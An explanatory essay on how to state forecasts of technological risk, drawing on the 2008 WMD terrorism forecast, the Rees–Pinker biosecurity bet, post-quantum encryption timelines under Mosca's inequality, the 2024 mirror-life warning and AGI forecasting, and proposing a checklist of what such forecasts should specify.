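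The commissioners also did not show how they had reached "more likely than not". The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complained that in over 100 pages they offered no explanation beyond saying that they had talked to many experts. Readers therefore could not check the reasoning, and could judge the forecast only by whether it came true.

### What a quiet five years can show

That result is less informative than it seems. If the chance of an event is p each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through n years without one is:

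chance of no event = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of five years without one is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the yearly chance is 1%, the chance of five years without one is 95%. Five uneventful years are therefore the more likely outcome in both cases, even though a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe would be alarming.

Quiet years do count for something. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the yearly risk is either 10% or 1%, with equal confidence in each. After five years without an event, the probability of the higher figure falls from 50% to 38%:

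0.59 / (0.59 + 0.95) = 0.38

After twenty years without the event, it falls to 13%. A single missed date should lower the estimate of the risk, but ruling out a high risk takes a long record.

The commission's forecast implied a risk of at least 13% a year, because at that rate the chance of an attack within five years is about half. The chance of no attack by the deadline would also have been about half, so five years without one would be only weak evidence against the forecast. The years since then are stronger evidence, because if the same risk had continued until late 2026, the chance of 18 years without such an attack would have been only about 8%. The risk may have changed over that time, but if the forecast meant an attack that kills many people, 13% a year now looks too high.

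### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2002 the astronomer Martin Rees predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that one incident of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months. The six months had to begin by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017, with $400 for charity at stake.

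In their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), Rees argued that rare, extreme events account for most of the risk, so years of steady improvement in health and safety can create false confidence. Pinker replied that nothing like this had ever happened, that few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous microbe. The barriers that made earlier biological weapons programmes fail support Pinker's argument about terrorism, but they are much less relevant to accidents in professional laboratories.

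Covid-19 then killed more than a million people within the period of the bet. Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so the winner depended on where the virus came from. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men decided to wait because they could not rule out a laboratory leak.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a rule for settling their bet, according to the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. None of the agencies had taken that position by December 2024, and Ridley thought "bureaucratic inertia" would decide the bet. They used a question on the forecasting site Metaculus to settle it. The question resolved as "No" in January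 2025, so Pinker won.

By then neither man thought a natural origin was more likely. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory, and Pinker put the chance of a leak at 60%. In *Betting men* (Pinker, 2024), a letter to the Spectator, Pinker called the bet's original terms "too-vague-to-settle" and agreed that winning it did not resolve the scientific question.

Experts still disagree about the origin of COVID. Weeks after the forecast's deadline, the CIA favoured a laboratory origin over a natural one with low confidence, though Fortune (2025) reports that the agency still considered both plausible. The CIA's assessment would not have counted even before the deadline, because the CIA is not a public health agency. Twenty-three scientists who had advised the World Health Organization on the question wrote in Nature's *COVID's origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence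 supports an animal origin.

The bet is therefore poor evidence about the size of the risk, whoever should have won. If the virus came from a laboratory, Rees was right about the harm and the date and lost on a technicality. But an accident among professionals would not support his other prediction, that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause such a disaster. If the virus came from animals, Pinker was right that no one would cause a catastrophe by 2020, but he would usually have been right even if the risk had been a few per cent a year.

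### Could the warning have prevented the harm?

A predicted harm may not happen because people heeded the warning, as with the town that strengthened its flood defences. John Vanston, a technology forecaster, writes that this often happens to the best forecasts. But anyone whose prediction turned out wrong can say the same, so the claim needs its own evidence.

One test of a warning is whether places that ignored it suffered more. Pinker listed the millennium bug among doomsday predictions that had proved false. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, and engineers feared these programs would fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Programmers had found and fixed real faults, so the warning prevented some failures. But Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less than the United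 States and also had few serious problems, which suggests the worst predictions were exaggerated. The comparison isn't perfect, because those countries relied less on old computer systems and benefited from repairs to software they bought from abroad.

The 2008 forecast is much harder to test this way. It covered the whole world, so there is no unwarned group to compare with, and intelligence agencies may have stopped plots without telling anyone. The condition also protected the commissioners from being wrong, because if no attack came, they could say that the world had acted in time.

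In January 2010 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated the forecast in a report card on the American government's progress. It gave the government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. A better response would mainly have limited the damage from an attack, so the grade doesn't rule out that someone prevented one. But it makes it hard to argue that the deadline passed without an attack because governments had done what the commission asked.

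## What should an account of timing and deployment state?

The 2008 forecast of a terrorist attack included a date and a likelihood, but people could still argue over whether it had failed because the commissioners never said how much harm an attack had to cause to count. The makers of driverless cars also gave dates, but they mostly ignored what had to happen between building a working car and running a large fleet. A writer can avoid most such problems by stating seven things.

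| What to state | Reason |
|---|---|
| The event, in terms an outsider can check | "AI arrives" could mean a laboratory result, a popular product or a changed economy, and these may come decades apart |
| Who must have the technology, and how many of them | One group with an engineered pathogen could cause a disaster, while mass unemployment takes thousands of employers |
| The start date and the population | Forty years from a discovery may be ten from the first product, and a share of firms is not a share of workers |
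| The steps that remain, and what limits each | Money can speed up the building of a factory but not the growing season of a crop |
| A range of dates, with probabilities | A single year gives no idea how surprising an earlier or later date would be |
| How long protection takes | The same date can leave plenty of time for one measure and too little for another |
| What evidence would change the estimate | Without this, a forecaster can explain away any result |

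These details can change what people decide to do. Sarma and colleagues cite 2024 exercises in which participants had to respond to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of work about as well as people. The participants' policy recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Listing the remaining steps also guards against the common mistake of assuming that a technology is likely because each step is likely. Suppose a technology needs four advances, and each has an 80% chance of happening within ten years. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them happen in that time is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The chance is higher if one development, such as a more capable AI system, would help with all four.

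A range without a probability can mislead. A forecaster who expects something in "10 to 30 years" may be 90% sure of that range or only 50% sure. If the remaining probability is split evenly between earlier and later dates, the chance that it happens in under ten years is 5% in the first case and 25% in the second.

### How a distant danger can call for action now

Most encryption on the internet relies on problems such as factoring a very large number, which would take ordinary computers far too long. A large enough quantum computer, which calculates using the physics of very small particles, could solve them quickly. Nobody is known to have built one, but an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them if one is built later.

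The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the timing problem as an inequality. An organisation needs to act now if

x + y > z

Suppose an organisation's data must stay secret for x years, the organisation needs y years to change its systems, and someone will be able to break its current encryption in z years. The organisation will send its last message under the old encryption y years from now, and that message must stay secret for another x years. If x + y is greater than z, someone will be able to read the message while it still needs to be secret.

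The inequality also means the organisation has to finish switching within z − x years. Suppose someone will be able to break the encryption in 15 years, and switching the systems takes 8 years.

| Data | Years of secrecy needed (x) | x + y | Latest time to finish switching (z − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login codes | 0 | 8 | In 15 years |
| Product plans | 5 | 13 | In 10 years |
| Commercial contracts | 10 | 18 | In 5 years |
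| Medical records | 30 | 38 | 15 years ago |

A company with only product plans to protect can wait two years before it starts. A company with ten-year contracts will expose whatever it sends between years five and eight, even if it starts today. It is already too late to protect all the medical records, since any message from the last 15 years that an adversary recorded will become readable while it is still sensitive. A faster switch would still reduce the number of new messages at risk.

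Nobody knows z, the time until someone can break the encryption. Suppose experts put the chance of this at 10% within 10 years, 30% within 15 and 50% within 20. A company whose x and y add up to 15 years looks safe if it plans around the 20-year midpoint, but it has a 30% chance of losing secrets. The early part of the range therefore matters more than the middle. The inequality can show that secrets are at risk, but not how much an organisation should spend to protect them, because it leaves out cost. It also doesn't account for the faults that a rushed change can introduce.

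If nothing has to stay secret, x is zero, and the rule is to start when protection takes longer than the time left. The same rule applies to risks from wide use. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments base labour policy on observed effects on jobs and wages, which are easier to measure than future capabilities. But they add that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes require years of legislation and administrative work. A government that waited for mass layoffs before starting would not have these programmes ready when people needed them.

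### The official dates and the discoveries of late 2026

Governments have set dates for moving to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, proposed discouraging the most common older methods after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to work out by 2028 what they had to change, to move their most important systems by 2031 and to finish by 2035.

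An organisation that finishes replacing its old encryption at the end of 2035 can protect a ten-year secret only if nobody can break that encryption before the end of 2045. For a 30-year secret, the encryption would have to hold until the end of 2065. The same national deadline can therefore be early enough for login codes but far too late for medical records, which is a good reason to move some systems years before others.

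On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a new attack, found by one of its AI models, on some of the mathematics behind the replacements. NIST's main post-quantum standards depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack would make security grow more slowly if engineers scaled the standards up. At the sizes now in use, the attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond anyone's reach. Ryan (2026) likewise concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack does not break the standards.

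The discovery still matters for timing, because it makes the security of the replacements less certain. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, though nobody yet knows whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. The group still advises organisations not to wait for something better, since a quantum computer could break the old encryption with far fewer resources than the new attack requires.

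It also encourages organisations to combine methods that rest on different mathematics. An attacker then has to break both, so if one method fails in 2035 and the other in 2050, a secret is safe until 2050. It recommends designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace a single method, which would make y much shorter the next time.

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, three American agencies disclosed a separate problem. They said AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

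The officials said this threat was in addition to the one from quantum computing. A forecaster who estimates z only from progress in quantum computers could miss it, because z is the time until anyone can first break the encryption by any method. If AI finds a weakness that an ordinary computer can exploit, z could be much shorter for the affected systems.

NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch, starting with high-risk systems, and called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections. Every deadline in the calculation depends on those projections. If z is five years shorter than expected, organisations have to finish the switch five years earlier, however long their data must stay secret.

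### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. Mirror life would be an organism in which every such molecule was reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make one. In their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), they judged that the ability to do so was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances.

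The accepted manuscript of *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* explains how mirror bacteria might evade immune defences and multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and have not reliably triggered antibodies. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could also find food, since some common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form.

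Adamala and her co-authors could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most began as sceptics, and some had wanted to create the bacteria themselves.

Two large obstacles to making a mirror bacterium remain. According to Think Global Health, where two of the scientists described the warning, nobody can yet make mirror versions of all the necessary parts, and nobody has created even an ordinary bacterium from entirely non-living parts. If researchers solve both problems, they could assemble a mirror bacterium in the same way as an ordinary one. Another possible route is to engineer an ordinary bacterium to produce mirror molecules and convert it step by step.

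The scientists recommended that governments not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders not support it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of the ingredients for mirror DNA. They did not want new limits on making individual mirror molecules for medicine, or on most research into building ordinary cells.

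This is how the warning compares with the seven items:

| Item | What the scientists stated | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Someone creates a living mirror bacterium | When an escape or attack might follow |
| Who | Only well-funded experts at first, but removing safeguards later would take moderate training | How many teams could do the first part |
| Start date and population | At least a decade, counting from 2024, for anyone in the world | Whether secret programmes might be ahead |
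| Remaining steps | Build an ordinary cell from non-living parts, and make all the parts in mirror form | How long each step should take |
| Range and probabilities | 10 to 30 years | Any probability |
| Time to protect | Medicines and other defences could not stop a worldwide spread, so prevention has to come first | How long it would take to agree on rules |
| Evidence | They would reconsider if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was safe | Which results would be compelling, or would bring the date forward |

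Overall, this account is much better than the 2008 forecast of a terrorist attack, because a reader can follow the reasoning from the remaining steps to the proposed rules. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Katarzyna Adamala, first author of the scientists' article, says that the forecast does not depend on breakthroughs that might never happen, and that she could list what remains to be done. But even a complete list would not show how long each task will take, and the scientists gave no odds that all the tasks would be finished by any date.

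An account should also state the range in calendar years, so that any change in a later estimate is obvious. The original warning's ten to 30 years would have been "between 2034 and 2054". *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), published by RAND nearly two years after the warning, again puts mirror life ten to 30 years away. If the original estimate was right and work has gone as expected, the range should now be about eight to 28 years. Perhaps progress has been slower than expected, or nobody has recalculated. The repeated figure only weakly confirms the original, because one of the guide's five authors had co-signed the warning.

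The best reason to act so early is that international rules take a long time. Scientists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed on the main treaty to limit them in 1987. If rules on mirror life took 13 years too, governments would agree on them in 2037, three years after the earliest date in the range. The proposed controls would also have to start before anyone could make a mirror bacterium, because they cover the genome and proteins that have to be made first.

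An early ban would also disrupt little work for now, since the scientists writing in Think Global Health knew of nobody still trying to create mirror life. Governments can therefore forbid such work before companies and careers depend on it, an opportunity they usually miss in Collingridge's dilemma. They can also lift a ban if new evidence is reassuring, but nobody could remove mirror bacteria that had spread through the world's soils and oceans.

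### Objections to the warning, and the response so far

*The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* argues that discussion has focused one-sidedly on dangers, and sets out possible benefits as well. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recalls that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis once imagined a separate mirror industry, whose organisms would neither infect other life nor catch its diseases. The isolation they hoped for now causes alarm, and Church later co-signed the warning. Adamala and colleagues reply that chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, so the extra benefit of creating the bacteria is small. That is a good answer for medicines, but it doesn't cover what scientists might learn from mirror life itself. Even so, that knowledge would hardly justify a risk this large.

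Others object to strict rules before there is more evidence. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, which reports on two meetings of biologists, social scientists and artists in Japan, concludes that safety management is essential but that rules should come from evidence and open discussion with society. Some of that evidence may be impossible to get, however. According to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, experts who met at the British government's science office in January 2025 noted that many of the risks would remain unclear unless mirror life came into being. Waiting for proof could therefore mean waiting until it was too late. Researchers can still test how immune systems react to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, and the scientists behind the warning recommended such tests.

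*Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, whose authors served on an American biosecurity advisory board, argues that such disputes are partly about values, so well-informed people can keep disagreeing. The first test in its recommended framework is whether an experiment would address a problem that must be solved to protect humanity from a significant threat. Creating mirror bacteria seems to fail that test, at least on the benefits proposed so far.

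One scientist who signed the warning told Stanford (2024) that they worried it could add to fear of biotechnology in general. The warning reduces that risk by specifying which research should continue.

Many scientists and official bodies have taken the warning seriously. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined its authors in declaring that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations that September. Further meetings took place in Paris and Manchester. Chemists have also proposed a way to detect mirror organisms by the light their molecules give off.

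These statements, meetings and proposals do not set enforceable limits. Ireland wrote in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (July 2026) that preventing mirror life was proving harder than one might expect. One problem is that regulators have to draw a line somewhere between a single mirror protein, which can be a useful medicine, and a complete set of them, which would be most of a mirror cell.

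### What forecasts of general AI add to the list

Sarma and colleagues' review of AGI forecasts identifies several weaknesses in how people make them. The seven items cover only some of these weaknesses.

The review first raises a problem with measurement. MMLU is a popular test with questions on 57 subjects. The best model scored about 43% when the test appeared in 2020, and by 2023 GPT-4 scored 86%, close to the 90% of human experts. But when researchers hid one of the possible answers to a question, GPT-4 could supply it 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen some of the test during training. A forecast that "AI will score 90%" would be easy to check, but that score might reveal little about what AI can do. A forecaster therefore has to state an event that outsiders can check and explain why the test is a good measure of the ability in question.

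Some researchers argue that AI improves too unevenly for AGI to be a single event. A system that outperforms people in 80% of fields could be close to doing so in all of them or very far away, depending on which fields are left. A forecaster can avoid much of this problem by predicting something narrower, such as when an AI system will first run a particular kind of experiment without help.

The seven items leave out where an estimate came from. Sarma and colleagues point out that one team or person usually builds each influential model of AI progress, and that other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results. Some models depend on estimates of the human brain's computing power that differ by orders of magnitude. An analysis of 95 old predictions about AI found no visible difference between those of experts and non-experts. Readers need to know how a forecaster reached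 a date and how accurate that method has been before.

Readers also need to know who funded the work behind an estimate. OpenAI funded the mathematics test FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. This gave outsiders a reason to want an independent test, though it doesn't show that the score was wrong. An account should therefore state, as an eighth item, how the estimate was made, who made it, and what they stood to gain from it.

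The other omission is how people respond to a forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. Chip companies came to treat the trend as a target, because any firm that fell behind would lose to its competitors. Moore later called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A warning can have the opposite effect. If governments ban mirror life and nobody has made it by 2054, the estimate of when it would become possible could still have been right.

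So a ninth item is what the forecaster assumes people will do. This is best stated by giving separate dates, for example one if funding continues and another if governments restrict the research. The condition in the 2008 forecast, "Unless the world acts decisively", is too vague for this. The assumption also affects how to read later evidence. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA has stopped AI companies' research on breaking encryption. If the report is right, a year without new discoveries would not show that today's encryption was safe, because fewer people would be looking for weaknesses.

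The review also shows how hard the item on evidence is to use, because a trigger helps little if it gives less notice than the response takes to prepare. One trigger it proposes for reconsidering slow forecasts is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of tasks that the best public models complete half the time would grow from 27 hours to 80, or two working weeks, in less than six months.

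Sarma and colleagues advise against policy responses that start automatically when AI reaches a milestone. AI has already passed professional exams and many other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any single one. Experts will often dispute what a new milestone means. A more modest commitment would be to review a policy by a fixed deadline once the evidence appears, and to decide in advance who will conduct the review.

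Even with a complete account, people who accept the same dates may disagree about whether to act because they weigh the possible harms differently. If a government acts too late, the damage is usually visible and people know whom to blame. Much of the harm from acting too early is hard to see, such as research that nobody pursued or small firms that could not afford to comply. Measures that are useful on any timetable, such as employing people who can test AI systems, avoid much of this disagreement.

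### When a warning has to be brief

A careful account takes time to write and read. The scientists who warned about mirror life produced a 300-page technical report, which they had time to do because they thought the danger was at least ten years away. A security agency that learns of a new attack on encryption may have only days. People who need to act on a warning can also miss its main message among long lists of conditions.

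An account should say when the technology is expected, even if space is short. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, describes the technology as possible "in the not-too-distant future", which one reader might take to mean five years and another fifty. The headline of Ireland's article says scientists are begging each other not to build mirror organisms "before it's too late". The text explains early on that mirror life is strictly hypothetical for now, but many people will see only the headline.

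A short warning can include most of what a reader needs. For example:

*Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet. Scientists think it could become possible between about 2034 and 2054. We may have no way to stop them spreading, so governments should ban attempts to create them now.*

That takes 35 words and covers the event, the range, the problem with protection and the action. A longer document can add the probabilities, the remaining steps, the evidence and the authors' reasoning. If there is room for one more detail, it should probably be the chance of the event happening before protection is ready, because that makes the warning urgent.

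Secrecy can limit what an account states more than length does. When American officials announced the discoveries about encryption in December 2026, they did not say which methods were affected. Soghoian argues that people were panicking without solid information, and that "panic is an expensive way to do major IT upgrades". A bank that doesn't know whether its systems are affected can replace everything at great cost, or do nothing and hope its systems are safe.

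The officials may have had a good reason not to name the weakness, because doing so before anyone has fixed it could help attackers. But they could still tell organisations in what order to check their systems and by what date to expect more information, without revealing where the weakness is.
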